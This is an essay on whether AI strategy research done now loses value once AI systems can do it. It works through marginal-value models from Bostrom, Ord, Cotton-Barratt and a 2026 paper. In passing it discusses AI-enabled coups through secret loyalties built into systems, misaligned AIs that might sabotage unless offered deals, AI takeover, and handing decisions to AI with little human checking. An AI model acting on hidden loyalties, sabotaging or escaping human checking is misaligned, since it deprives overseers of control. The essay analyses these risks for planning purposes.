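# Leaving strategy research to later AI: when work done today is worth less than work done with AI help

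## What it means to leave research to later AI

Strategy research on AI is research into which outcomes of the AI transition to aim for, which risks matter most and what to do about them. The AI transition is the period in which AI systems come to do most of the thinking work that people do now. Strategy research does not include carrying out a plan, for example by running a safety test or drafting a bill.

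Many strategy researchers expect AI systems to take over much of their work, possibly within a few years, and perhaps to do it better. If so, some of what they could study today will soon take little effort to find out. How much does that lower the value of studying it now, and which questions should people still work on right away?

### The questions and the people who study them

80,000 Hours, in its career guide *Macrostrategy research*, guesses that "probably only dozens of people" do dedicated work of this kind on AI. Its clearest example of an organisation doing this work is Forethought, a research group that studies how to handle very fast AI progress.

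One of the field's questions is how to govern the settlement of space. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate that ten billion one-kilogram probes could reach 99% of the speed of light on less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute. They also think that settlers could defend a star system fairly easily, so whoever arrives first might keep it for good. That makes the rules for a first claim unusually important. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* counts 400 to 500 people working on space governance in general, and fewer than five working on it with the very long run in mind. The second number is old and has probably grown, since Forethought's *Our research* now lists one paper by three authors on whether a first mover could lock everyone else out of space, and another by two more on how to police distant colonies. The latter, Delaney and Taylor's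 *A nightwatchman on every probe*, proposes that every departing probe carry an AI that enforces a narrow universal code.

A coup carried out with AI is a more immediate worry. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone. The head of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into systems that an army later uses, or a few officials could keep the AI systems best at planning and hacking to themselves. Their remedies include audits for secret loyalties and a rule that governments buy critical systems from several suppliers.

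Another question is what people owe AI systems. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or will be agents in a sense that matters morally. That possibility raises practical problems. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that one vote per running copy would give most political power to whichever system copied itself fastest. Eleos AI, the nonprofit that Robert Long founded to work on such problems, had three people when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him in November 2025. One of the five priorities in its *Research priorities for AI welfare* is to use AI progress to advance welfare research.

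### What one more year of work is worth

All three questions are important, but whether a researcher should spend next year on one of them depends on the marginal value of that work, which is the benefit of one more unit of work given all the work that others do or will do on the same question. Suppose five people each spend a year on the problem of sharing out star systems, and a sixth is considering doing the same. If nobody else ever works on the problem, the sixth person would contribute a sixth of all the work it ever gets. If AI systems also put in the equivalent of 10,000 researcher-years before anyone has to decide, the sixth person's share drops to about one part in 10,000, even though the problem is just as important.

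That example counts AI research labour, the amount of research AI systems can do, in human-researcher equivalents. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a similar measure, the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution. Based on the trends of early 2025, they expected AI research labour to grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. How much of that labour would go to strategy is a separate question.

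The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the underlying point about time in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more capable than people. On Bostrom's account, a discovery moves the arrival of a piece of information from a later date to an earlier one. Its value is the value of having the information during the interval, and that may be tiny even when the information is precious. Bostrom repeats a colleague's barb about the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics: it shows that the winner could have done something important, and didn't. If someone else would soon have found the proof, the world gained only a head start. Bostrom weighs that head start against whatever else so able a mind could have done with the time. (This assumes the mathematician would have been good at something else, which is not obvious.)

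A short head start can still be very valuable, because somebody may put the result to practical use immediately or other theorists may build on it. Bostrom counts the second case only if the further work is itself important and urgent.

Suppose a researcher works out in 2027 how best to share out star systems, and AI systems would have reached the same answer in 2031. Write b(t) for the benefit of having the answer available in year t. The early work is then worth

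b(2027) + b(2028) + b(2029) + b(2030)

and nothing more, because from 2031 everyone would have had the answer anyway. If no decision in those four years uses it, every term is zero and so is the sum. It makes no difference how deep the answer is or how many galaxies it concerns. But let governments negotiate a space treaty in 2029, and give the answer a one-in-ten chance of improving the text. Now the work is worth a tenth of the improvement, and the improvement may last for centuries. All of it counts towards b(2029), since that is when having the answer made the difference.

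Early work on AI welfare may be an example of a head start that somebody used. 80,000 Hours credits Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman with pioneering the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, when it looked remote from policy. It notes that the subject is now on the agenda at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. 80,000 Hours is recruiting for the field, which is a reason for some caution about its account, and nobody can say how much later the subject would have come up without Bostrom and Shulman.

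Bostrom applied the argument to philosophy. He argued that superintelligent systems, or even moderately enhanced humans, would do better than today's thinkers on fundamental questions. Philosophers could therefore put off "some of the eternal questions for a little while" and work instead on making it more likely that competent successors will exist.

An earlier chapter of the same book makes clear that this does not cover all of philosophy. Bostrom thinks an AI with roughly sound habits of inference would correct moderate errors in its starting beliefs as evidence came in. Errors in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, look more dangerous. An AI that starts with a bad enough decision theory may never see a reason to switch, or may see it too late. For example, an agent that gives in to blackmail gains little from resolving to resist once a credible threat has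 arrived. People would therefore need at least a passable decision theory before they built the system.

One reader rejected the advice outright in the comments on *Superintelligence 29*, the last instalment of an online reading group on the book. This reader wrote that the book's hardest problems concern what "value" means, and that the ideal policy would be to slow all scientific advance until philosophy catches up. This view is closer to Bostrom's than it sounds, because if people must know what they value before they build a superintelligent system, then this philosophical work has a deadline, and by Bostrom's own test it comes first.

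In the chapter, Bostrom gives strategy research top priority, alongside building a community of capable people and donors, on the grounds that a small extra effort makes a large difference and that early insight makes later effort more effective. Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar later applied the test to strategy research itself in *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026; "punt" is slang for putting something off). MacAskill and Moorhouse had already written that, before the fastest period of AI progress ended, AI could improve on big-picture strategic work like their own.

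### Drug discovery, the simple case

MacAskill and Moorhouse give drug discovery as an example of work that can wait. If AI is about to make the search for new drugs much faster, a person who looks for drug candidates by hand today makes a difference only until the AI arrives. After that, later finds will have "swamped" the early ones.

They offer this as a concession to a sceptic who thinks only alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, needs work now. The sceptic argues that a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make every other problem moot, while an aligned one would solve those problems for us. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the general claim but accept it for some technologies. For instance, they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology because it will probably come late, though they would still like a few people to build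 up expertise.

Drug discovery is simple because its b(t) is easy to picture. A drug that reaches patients four years early helps four years' worth of patients, and a clinical trial shows whether it works. Waiting does not spoil anything for the patients of 2040 either. (Even here the swamping may be incomplete. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slow experiments to hold drug development back compared with mathematics or computer science, so a candidate that enters trials early could keep part of its lead.)

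Strategy questions are messier in each of these ways. Nobody can run a trial of a scheme for dividing galaxies. And if a small group seizes a country in 2029, the better advice available in 2031 may reach only that group.

### Putting off the research, the decision or the action

"Leave it for later" can mean postponing the research on a question, the decision that the research would inform, or the action that carries out the decision. People can agree about one of these and disagree about another.

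MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the idea of an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or without wide approval. This delay would give time for AI-assisted research on how to share out the stars. But governments would have to decide early to hold back, and somebody would have to work out beforehand what the agreement should contain. So postponing one piece of research can create an immediate need for another.

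People can also decide now and act later. The same authors propose that people agree in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Their example is the point when AI systems have automated half the labour of machine learning researchers.

AI welfare is already a practical question because companies train and run AI systems every day. A company that puts off research into whether those systems can suffer still has to treat them somehow in the meantime. Anthropic, for example, did not wait for a settled theory of machine consciousness before acting. *Digital minds in 2025*, a review of that year's developments, reports that the company introduced a "bail button" for distressed behaviour that year.

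### Postponing and handing over

"Deferring" to AI can mean postponing or handing over. Postponing a question means leaving it for later researchers who will have AI help, though people still pick the questions, read the answers and decide. Some writers use "deferring to AIs" for handing over, which means letting AI systems do the research and make the decisions with little human checking. Bostrom's phrase "more competent successors" could cover either meaning.

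Postponing works if the AI help arrives before the decision and people can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Handing over requires more, because the AI must be trustworthy on matters where nobody can check it. Someone can therefore consistently support postponing and strongly oppose handing over.

Some arrangements fall in between. In one that Bostrom describes, an AI that only answers questions predicts what a more powerful system would do if people switched it on. Human reviewers look at the forecast and may veto the plan, but only a few times. The limit is meant to make them use the veto to prevent catastrophes, rather than to tailor the future to their present tastes.

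Both meanings assume that capable AI help is coming, but some people put off work for a different reason. In an interview reproduced in *Superintelligence 29*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. He said the problem was too far off for anyone to know how to work on it productively. One reader replied that overcrowding on Mars would be obvious, whereas people might not notice when AI safety work becomes feasible, and that point might come too late.

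### Where things stand, and five positions

Researchers already face this choice in December 2026. AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But there is no way to check advice about coups or star systems that compares to checking a proof by computer.

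The four-year example assumed that the AI help would arrive on schedule, that nobody would need the answer sooner, that an early answer would not speed up later research, and that people could rely on what the AI found. Much of the disagreement about postponing research is over which of these assumptions hold.

- Postpone whatever can wait: Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar want strategy researchers to give priority to questions that people must answer before large amounts of AI help arrive.
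- Apply only a discount: because the help may not come in time, its prospect should reduce the value of work on later questions in line with how likely it is, without ruling that work out.
- Prepare for the decisions that come first: some challenges arise, and some chances to influence the outcome disappear, before AI can be of much use, so people should work on those now.
- Lay foundations for later AI research: clearer concepts and better-posed questions could make the AI's work more productive, even on problems that people have no hope of finishing themselves.
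- Prepare the handover itself: if AI systems are going to do most of the strategy research anyway, present effort may do the most good by making sure that they do it well and that people have grounds to trust the results.

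## The case for postponing every question that can wait

The philosopher Toby Ord made an early argument for putting off research on distant problems, though he barely mentioned AI help. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), he asked when people should do different kinds of work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He advised spending the next decade mostly on finding the right direction and building up resources, and leaving more of the research on specific risks for the decades after that.

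### Nearsightedness

Ord imagines someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that another risk or another part of the AI problem mattered more, that regulation would have done more good than technical work, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Nobody could blame her for not foreseeing this, but Ord thinks she exposed herself to bad luck unnecessarily, because she could have waited until she knew more.

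He calls the underlying difficulty nearsightedness. The further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and where effort would help.

Some work still benefits from an early start. One example is course setting, because a movement that is training specialists for the wrong problem wastes less effort if it finds out in year one than in year nine. Ord also includes self-improvement, meaning lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, which is worth more at the start of a career than at the end. Another of his examples is growth, meaning work that produces more workers or money later. He thinks an early hour of recruiting could well yield a hundred later hours, at least until the movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest, but he warns that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. Money,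 advocates and political influence also suffer less from nearsightedness, because people can use them on whatever problem turns out to matter.

Ord finds it "quite plausible" that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction has ten times as much value. These are guesses, and he gives no calculation for them. Together they imply that an hour spent now on growth or direction is worth a hundred times as much as an hour spent now on specific research. He allows for some early research on specific risks, for example to find out whether a risk is real, to give the subject academic standing, or to give a movement something concrete to gather around, but he values it for its effects on direction and growth.

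Ord based his timetable on a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among respondents from a list of the top 100 AI researchers. He concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. The decade he set aside for growth ended in 2024, so even on his schedule more of the specific research should be under way by now. Nearsightedness is still a good reason to postpone AI questions that remain far off, such as how to divide galaxies, but it is a much weaker reason to postpone a question that governments may face in 2028.

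### Scenarios that only today's researchers can reach

A survey like that can be wrong in either direction. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) considers what follows if AI might come much earlier than expected. It compares safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. In the later case, many more people will have worked on the problem by the time anyone needs the solution, and they will live in a richer world. In the early case, only the people already around can help, so each of them contributes a larger share of the total work.

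He put this into a formula. Write S for the problem of AI that comes soon and L for the problem of AI that comes later. The value of one more unit of work on S, relative to one more unit on L, is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant work done now will be, given nearsightedness, and r is the total work that will be done on the problem before people need a solution. L is in the numerator of the last ratio because an extra unit of work adds less value when the total is larger.

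Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford for estimates. Their median answers were 0.22 for the probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to 3.3. So although they thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely as late AI, their estimates implied that an extra unit of work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable.

That number is very uncertain. Eight people estimated the probabilities, but only five estimated each of the other ratios, and their answers for total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. Multiplying the lowest answers gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153.

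The formula also assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes the opposite extreme, where attention to a problem attracts more attention, so anyone who raises the total work done so far by 1% keeps the total 1% higher permanently. The comparison then depends on the amount of past work instead of future work. The median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much work as early AI, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, which makes work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. He thought the truth lay between the two models and leaned weakly towards more work on early AI.

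He also suspected that people avoid such work because they hate looking silly. If somebody spends twenty years on a scenario with a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, people will probably conclude in hindsight that the chance was always close to zero. By "soon" he meant any time up to 2035, and the early scenario looks much more likely now than it did to his colleagues.

Neither Ord nor Cotton-Barratt gives AI systems a real part in the later research. Ord mentions in passing that people may later build tools that make the work easier. If AI systems do much of the research themselves, there could be hundreds of times as much later work as earlier work, instead of ten.

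### The argument of 2026

In February 2026 Cotton-Barratt returned to the subject with Lizka Vaintrob and Rose Hadshar. *Which questions can't we punt?* starts from the premise that AI strategy has more open questions than the people in the field can work on. This seems likely for a field with perhaps a few dozen dedicated researchers, and the argument depends on it, because with enough people for every question nobody would have to choose among them.

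They then expect AI help, along with growing human attention, to give humanity far more capacity for strategy research at some point. Once that happens, work done today may turn out to have been worth orders of magnitude less than it seemed. The exceptions are work that helps people before the new capacity arrives and work that makes the AI help come sooner or work better. They therefore conclude that strategy researchers should prioritize decisions that people cannot put off until then.

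The argument also assumes that AI progress is somewhat continuous, so that small transformations usually come before the corresponding big ones. If AI went from its present level to superintelligence in a few weeks, there would be no period when people had strong AI advisers and most of the big decisions were still ahead.

To make "until then" concrete, Vaintrob and colleagues define an early period that ends a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's level. The extra weeks give the new capacity time to produce something. Their "eyeballed guess" is that this will take five years, with a range of about 1.5 to 15. Counted from when they wrote, the period would end in early 2031, with a range from mid-2027 to 2041.

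It is unclear how much will happen before AI can give much strategic advice. If AI becomes good at strategy later than at most other things, people may have to deal with large changes in the economy, politics and war without much of that advice. If it becomes good at strategy early, the period before then may be fairly quiet.

The advice to wait will still apply in 2031. Even deep into an intelligence explosion, waiting longer will bring more and better research, so strategy researchers should still postpone whatever can wait. The paper also recommends spending a little effort on a rough answer even to questions that look safe to postpone, in case that judgement is wrong.

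### How much value the later work removes

How large the loss is depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a question receives A units of work in total before anyone has to decide, and the benefit grows with the logarithm of that total:

B = k log A

where the constant k reflects how important and how tractable the question is. The value of one more unit is the slope of this curve, which is k/A (with natural logarithms). If later AI research raises the total to 100A, the slope falls to k/(100A). A question that will get the extra work therefore has to be 100 times as important as one that will not, other things being equal, before it deserves the next year of somebody's time.

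The logarithm can be explained by a simple model that Cotton-Barratt had described earlier, in which work on a problem achieves nothing until the total effort reaches some threshold, at which point the problem is solved. Nobody knows the threshold in advance. Someone might think a problem will need between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years but have no idea where in that range, so that each tenfold step is equally likely to contain the threshold. Each of the four steps then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. One more researcher-year adds about 0.2 percentage points if the problem is going to get 50 researcher-years, but only about 0.002 if it is going to get 5,000.

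Some evidence suggests that whole research fields follow the same curve. In an essay on what he calls the law of logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher's observation that first-rate scientific discoveries come at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially, as a logarithmic curve predicts. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt notes that the easiest discoveries running out may not be the only reason.

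But he also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's count of first-rate contributors, which fits a logarithm only in mature fields and fits a square root better in young ones. How well the number of such contributors tracks progress is unclear. AI strategy is a very young field. If B = k√A, the next unit of work is worth k/(2√A), so a hundredfold rise in total work makes the next unit 10 times less valuable instead of 100 times. That is still a big loss, but an exceptional question could make up for it.

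Another complication is that research capacity is a rate, while A is a running total. Suppose people put 10 researcher-years a year into a question, for a total of 50 by 2031, and capacity then jumps overnight to 1,000 a year. When the early period ends two months later, the total is about 217, only four times the unaided total. A year after that, it is about 1,217, or 24 times. If capacity had instead climbed steadily to the hundredfold mark over the five years, the total would already be more than 20 times the unaided total by the end of the climb. So a question that comes due right at the end of the early period may lose much less than you would expect from the headline figure, while one that comes due in 2035 may lose far more.

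All of these figures take the later work for granted, and it may not come.

### Questions to keep

Vaintrob and colleagues sort the questions they would not postpone into five clusters. Many concern the early period itself, which they think other people wrongly treat as settled except for implementation. These include the order in which AI capabilities will arrive, whether the industry will shrink to a handful of companies, and which institutions AI will weaken first. They also ask how soon AI will be able to help with strategy, and their whole argument depends on the answer.

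A second group of questions concerns dangers that could arrive before AI can help with the research. Arguments about AI systems seizing power usually involve superintelligence, so the authors want to know whether weaker systems could pose a similar threat. They ask the same about coups and biological weapons. They also want people to work out in advance which checks and balances will fail once AI systems do much of society's work, because waiting to see which ones fail would be too late. A more mundane danger is that early AI systems will overwhelm researchers with convincing but worthless analysis.

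To finish the early period in a good position, people also need some idea of what a good position is and which early choices will be hard to reverse. But the authors would look only as far as a "foresight horizon", such as the point when the world economy is a hundred times its present size. In principle, one could start from the best possible far future and reason backwards to the present. The authors doubt that anyone can do this reliably across several eras, each with choices that nobody can picture yet.

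The remaining clusters are about influence and concepts. People may be able to affect which uses of AI come first, for instance by speeding up tools that help the public reason well. Tools that help people coordinate are a harder case, since they could also help bad actors collude. On concepts, the paper calls for clearer ideas of what kind of thing an AI system is and what the main dangers are, partly because better concepts might make later AI research more productive.

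The authors think more of the field should ask what people need to understand in the next few years, but they do not want everyone to work this way. They also see a place for people who start from whatever will matter most in the end, and for people who follow their curiosity.

### Questions to drop

These arguments reverse the burden of proof for questions about later stages. A researcher should assume that such a question can wait unless there is a positive reason to think it is timely. It is not enough that the area is important and few people have worked on it.

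A question that is neglected in 2026, such as how to govern distant star systems, may have thousands of AI researchers working on it in 2032. This weakens a common reason for choosing a problem, which is that few people are working on it now.

The paper applies the presumption area by area, including to deals with AIs and acausal trade. In a deal with an AI, people offer a possibly misaligned system something it wants in return for cooperation. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate or affect one another, where each does its part because it expects the other to reason the same way.

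| Area | Postpone | Keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI systems that could lead on to later rules; what legal systems do now, and what else could do it |
| Alignment of superintelligence | Plans that drop superintelligence into a world otherwise like today's; theories of agents as their intelligence goes to a limit | Misalignment in earlier systems; which pressures decide what kinds of AI systems companies build; better concepts |
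| Coups that need strong AI | Direct defences against them | Defences against nearer coups; coalitions and precedents that would help later |
| Space governance | How to split up galaxies and enforce the split | Concepts, coalitions and some scoping of what might happen in the middle of the transition |
| Deals with AIs | Exactly which goals would make a misaligned AI prefer a deal to sabotage | Whether AI systems capable of deals will arrive before people want to make them; how long it takes to build support |
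| Acausal trade | Most arguments about what it implies in practice | Firmer foundations; any cases that could matter early |

They treat AI welfare in the same way, though which norms people need to set early is more contentious there.

Both reasons for waiting apply to research on legal systems for superintelligent agents. It is hard to know whether people will be trying to coexist with such agents, or whether the same kinds of law would matter if they were. If the problem does come up, lawyers will have AI help and much better information.

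In most areas the authors would still study when a question will arise, since one that looks distant might come up within the early period. Anyone planning for that possibility should picture the world in which it happens, which may be an odd one. For example, a researcher who wants a policy in case governments start dividing up star systems in 2029 should ask what would have had to happen by then. The typical scenario, in which the issue arrives after decades of growth, would be a poor guide. Cotton-Barratt made a similar point in 2015 about preparing for the early scenarios separately.

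The table depends on forecasts that the authors admit they mostly do not defend. They would do little of the work on deals with AIs now because they do not expect such deals to matter for safety during the early period. Someone who expects AI agents to be bargaining with companies by 2028 could accept the whole argument and still work full time on deals. The table is therefore better evidence of what its three authors expected in early 2026 than of which questions can wait.

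One prompt for readers with different forecasts is to imagine being a year into an intelligence explosion, after things have gone badly wrong, and to ask what they would wish they had understood sooner.

### Why waiting alone gains nothing

Waiting for better tools only sometimes saves time. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999), a partly joking paper by astronomers at the University of Arizona, calculates when it does for a researcher with a long calculation to run and the money for one computer. At the time, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every 18 months. At that rate, a calculation that would take less than 26 months on a current machine finishes earliest if it starts immediately, but for anything longer it is better to wait. A 41-month calculation finishes soonest if the researcher waits a year,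 then buys a faster machine and runs it for 26 months, which saves about three months.

The same formula works for a research project that speeds up as AI improves. Let C be the length of the job at today's speed, d the time in which the speed doubles, and w the wait before starting. The job ends after

w + C/2^(w/d)

Take a job of 36 months and a doubling time of six months.

| Wait (months) | Work after the wait (months) | Job ends in month |
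| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 6 | 18 | 24 |
| 12 | 9 | 21 |
| 18 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| 24 | 2.25 | 26.25 |

The best wait is about 12 months, and the job then ends at month 21. That looks like a strong case for doing no work in the first year.

But the astronomer in this story buys one computer and is stuck with it. A strategy researcher can start today and change to a better AI model whenever one comes out. With continuous switching, the work done by month T is

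(d/ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

measured in months of work at today's speed. This reaches 36 at about month 14, seven months before the researcher who waited. By month 12 the one who started immediately has done 26 of the 36 months' worth, and the other has not begun.

Steven Byrnes (2023) makes a similar point without the arithmetic in *"Endgame safety" for AGI*. By "endgame safety" he means the safety work left for the last moments before, or even after, people are experimenting with artificial general intelligence (AGI) powerful enough to get permanently out of control. He agrees that some work has to happen then, since nobody can look for bugs in code that does not exist yet. But he objects to reaching the endgame quickly so that this work can start. He compares that to having every safety researcher hibernate for some number of years and then carry on, which is strictly worse than having them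 do what they can during those years and also carry on afterwards.

In the table, a researcher who starts immediately puts in 14 months of work, one who waits a year puts in 9 months, and one who waits two years puts in a little over two months. Waiting delays the answer but takes much less of a scarce researcher's time, which is useful only if the researcher has something better to do in the meantime.

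Suppose the same researcher faces two questions, each of which would take 36 months at today's speed. A government needs one answer by month 15 and the other by month 30. If she takes the urgent question first, she finishes it in month 14 and the other in month 19, both on time. In the reverse order she still finishes both by month 19, but the urgent answer is four months late. Taking the urgent question first is better even if the other is far more important, because she answers the important one on time either way. This depends on the tools continuing to improve. If they stopped improving now, she would finish the first question in month 36 and the second in month 72, missing both deadlines.

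Byrnes does something similar. Other safety researchers sometimes ask him how he thinks people will build AGI, and he declines to say because, if he is right, his answer might speed it up. He suggests they either work on something else until somebody publishes the missing piece or plan for each possible answer.

He is much less willing to assume that late researchers will be better placed overall. They will know more about how AGI works, but they will be in a hurry, because someone less careful may deploy a system first. Hiring a hundred times as many people will not make the work go a hundred times faster, and many of the recruits will need training. A researcher in 2023 could still hope to influence which approach to AGI companies took, but close to AGI, no alternative could catch up with the leading one. Late researchers may also see a fault in a working system without knowing how to fix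 it, and the fix might be to discard the whole design when there is no time left to build another.

AI research labour solves part of the hiring problem, since a company can run as many copies of a trained system as its computers allow, but it does not remove the time pressure. The deadline for answering a strategy question should therefore be when people have to start acting on the answer, which may be years before the decision takes effect. If a legislature needs three years to change how it oversees an army run by AI systems, and the change has to be in force by 2031, advice that arrives in 2030 is two years late.

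## The reply that uncertainty justifies a discount, not a rule

The case for postponing assumes that AI systems will do a lot of strategy research before anyone needs the answers. Ord questioned this in a comment under *Which questions can't we punt?*. He agreed that the argument works if people can tell which topics will get more than 100 times as much work as they could put in themselves. But he was very unsure about that, and thought the uncertainty substantially weakened the conclusion.

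### What a 50% chance does to the sums

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI does 100 times as much work as people have done on some late-stage question before it comes up. Otherwise it does almost none, perhaps because the one company with strong enough AI never uses it for that. On the logarithmic curve from the previous section, another year of human work keeps its full value if the AI work never comes, and about 1% of its value if it does. Its expected value is therefore

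0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

of what it would be with no prospect of AI help, or roughly half. For a chance p, the fraction left is (1 − p) + p/100.

| Chance of 100 times as much AI work in time | Value left | Extra importance needed to make up for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51% | 2 times |
| 80% | 21% | 5 times |
| 90% | 11% | 9 times |
| 99% | 2% | 50 times |
| 100% | 1% | 100 times |

So someone who thinks the chance is 50% needs a late-stage question to be only twice as important as the alternative, instead of 100 times. Ord thinks people meet that lower threshold fairly often, because the value of one person's work varies so much by topic. A lawyer who has spent ten years on space treaties could easily be more than twice as useful on the rules for claiming star systems as on preventing coups. At 90%, the threshold rises to about ten times as important, which Ord calls "quite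 strong". He concludes that timing should be an important factor in choosing a topic, but shouldn't rule topics out by itself.

### Dividing up a field's effort

A whole field also has to decide how many people to put on each topic. Write k for a topic's importance, h for the human work on it, and q for the chance that AI does *not* make that work redundant. If the AI work does arrive, a little more or less human work hardly changes the total. The part of the expected benefit that people can affect is therefore about

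q × k × log h

and the next unit of human work adds qk/h. If that figure were higher for one topic than for another, somebody should switch. The best division makes it equal everywhere, which means that h is proportional to q × k.

Suppose three equally important topics share 30 researchers, and the chances that AI leaves the work undone are 100%, 50% and 10%. The rule assigns the topics about 19, 9 and 2 people. If the last topic is five times as important as the others, the split becomes 15, 7.5 and 7.5.

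Vaintrob and colleagues allowed for a small amount of work on late-stage questions as a hedge. Ord thinks his calculations justify more, especially on topics that look more important or easier to make progress on. Whether the field should move people towards early questions or away from them depends on how it divides its time now, and neither side gives figures for that.

The rule also assumes that returns are logarithmic. If they instead follow a square root, which may fit a young field better, the best amount of work falls with roughly the square of q. A topic with a 50% chance of becoming redundant deserves a little over a quarter as much work as an equally important topic with no chance of becoming redundant. A topic with a 90% chance deserves about 1% as much, which is close to the small hedge that Vaintrob and colleagues had in mind.

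### When AI does only part of the work

Ord warned that his choice between no appreciable AI help and an overwhelming amount might be distorting the result, and said he wasn't sure of the best way to relax it. One simple way is to add a middle case. The following numbers are invented for illustration. People do 10 units of work on a question. There is a 30% chance that AI adds nothing, a 30% chance that it adds 10 units, and a 40% chance that it adds 1,000. Compared with a world in which AI never touches the question, the next unit of human work is worth

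0.3 × 10/10 + 0.3 × 10/20 + 0.4 × 10/1,010 ≈ 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.004

or about 45%.

Almost all of the remaining value comes from the two cases in which AI does little. If AI might do a million units instead of 1,000, the answer is still 45%. Planning for the average amount of AI work, 403 units here, would be a bad mistake, because the same formula would then give 10/413, or about 2%. So the amount of research AI could eventually do hardly matters for this purpose, and a researcher needs to know how likely AI is to do very little on this particular question before the deadline.

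### Planning for the worlds without help

Cotton-Barratt accepted the mathematics in his answer to Ord, but objected that applying a "haircut" to the value of a topic may be the wrong way to think about it. If work on a late-stage question is valuable only in worlds where AI gives little help with strategy, researchers should picture those worlds explicitly and plan for them.

This could change the work itself. Someone who expects plenty of AI advice might write a long theoretical paper on star systems for later AI to build on. Without that advice, a hurried official may have nothing else to read, and a short list of workable rules would be more useful. Ord agreed that conditioning on the absence of help is technically correct. He thought it was fairly easy within a project, where the researcher can imagine that no advanced AI advice arrives in time, but harder when choosing between projects.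 He wasn't sure it would change the simpler analysis much.

The discount would change if people have more influence in worlds with AI help than in worlds without it, or the reverse. If a unit of work achieves five times as much in worlds without help, a 90% chance of help leaves it with about half its ordinary value instead of a tenth. If it achieves a fifth as much, only about 2% is left. Cotton-Barratt expects worlds without timely help to go significantly worse, but he points out that this doesn't settle where an extra person makes more difference, and he said he was unsure. A world in serious trouble may have a great deal to gain from good advice, or it may be past helping.

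Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The 2027 world is the closest to one without AI help, because it leaves little time to use AI labour under human control before superintelligence arrives. For reducing the risk of an AI takeover, Forethought thinks experienced people who can start immediately probably have the most influence in the 2027 world, while donors have more in worlds nearer 2035. For improving the future in other ways, it tentatively favours longer timelines. Two contributors also estimated how good the future would be if humanity avoids a takeover. Their estimates were 29% and 54% higher for 2035 than for 2027. They add that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have reversed the result, so the estimates are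 weak evidence for any particular number.

Cotton-Barratt also suggested making it more likely that AI help arrives in time. The logarithmic curve gives some idea of how valuable that is. For a question with 10 units of human work and a 50% chance of 1,000 units of AI work, one more unit of human work raises the expected benefit by about 0.048k. Raising the chance of AI help from 50% to 51% raises it by nearly as much, about 0.046k, and better AI tools for strategy would help with many questions at once. Nobody in the exchange estimates how much work it takes to raise the chance by one percentage point. Ord agreed that this kind of work could be very important, and added that its value is, if anything, easier to see for someone who treats the AI help as uncertain.

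### Can anyone be more than 90% sure?

Ord and Cotton-Barratt disagree most clearly about how confident anyone can be that AI help will come. This matters because, in the table, raising that confidence from 80% to 99% cuts the value of present work by a further factor of ten.

Ord finds it hard to be more than 90% confident that a key issue will get very large amounts of AI analysis before it comes to a head, though he thinks that confidence is possible for a few issues. Too many things could prevent it: researchers outside the AI companies may not have access to the best tools, the answer may be needed early because ideas take time to spread, or AI may get good at engineering well before it gets good at philosophy. Even if these three problems are independent and each has only a 5% chance of arising, the chance of avoiding them all is about 86%.

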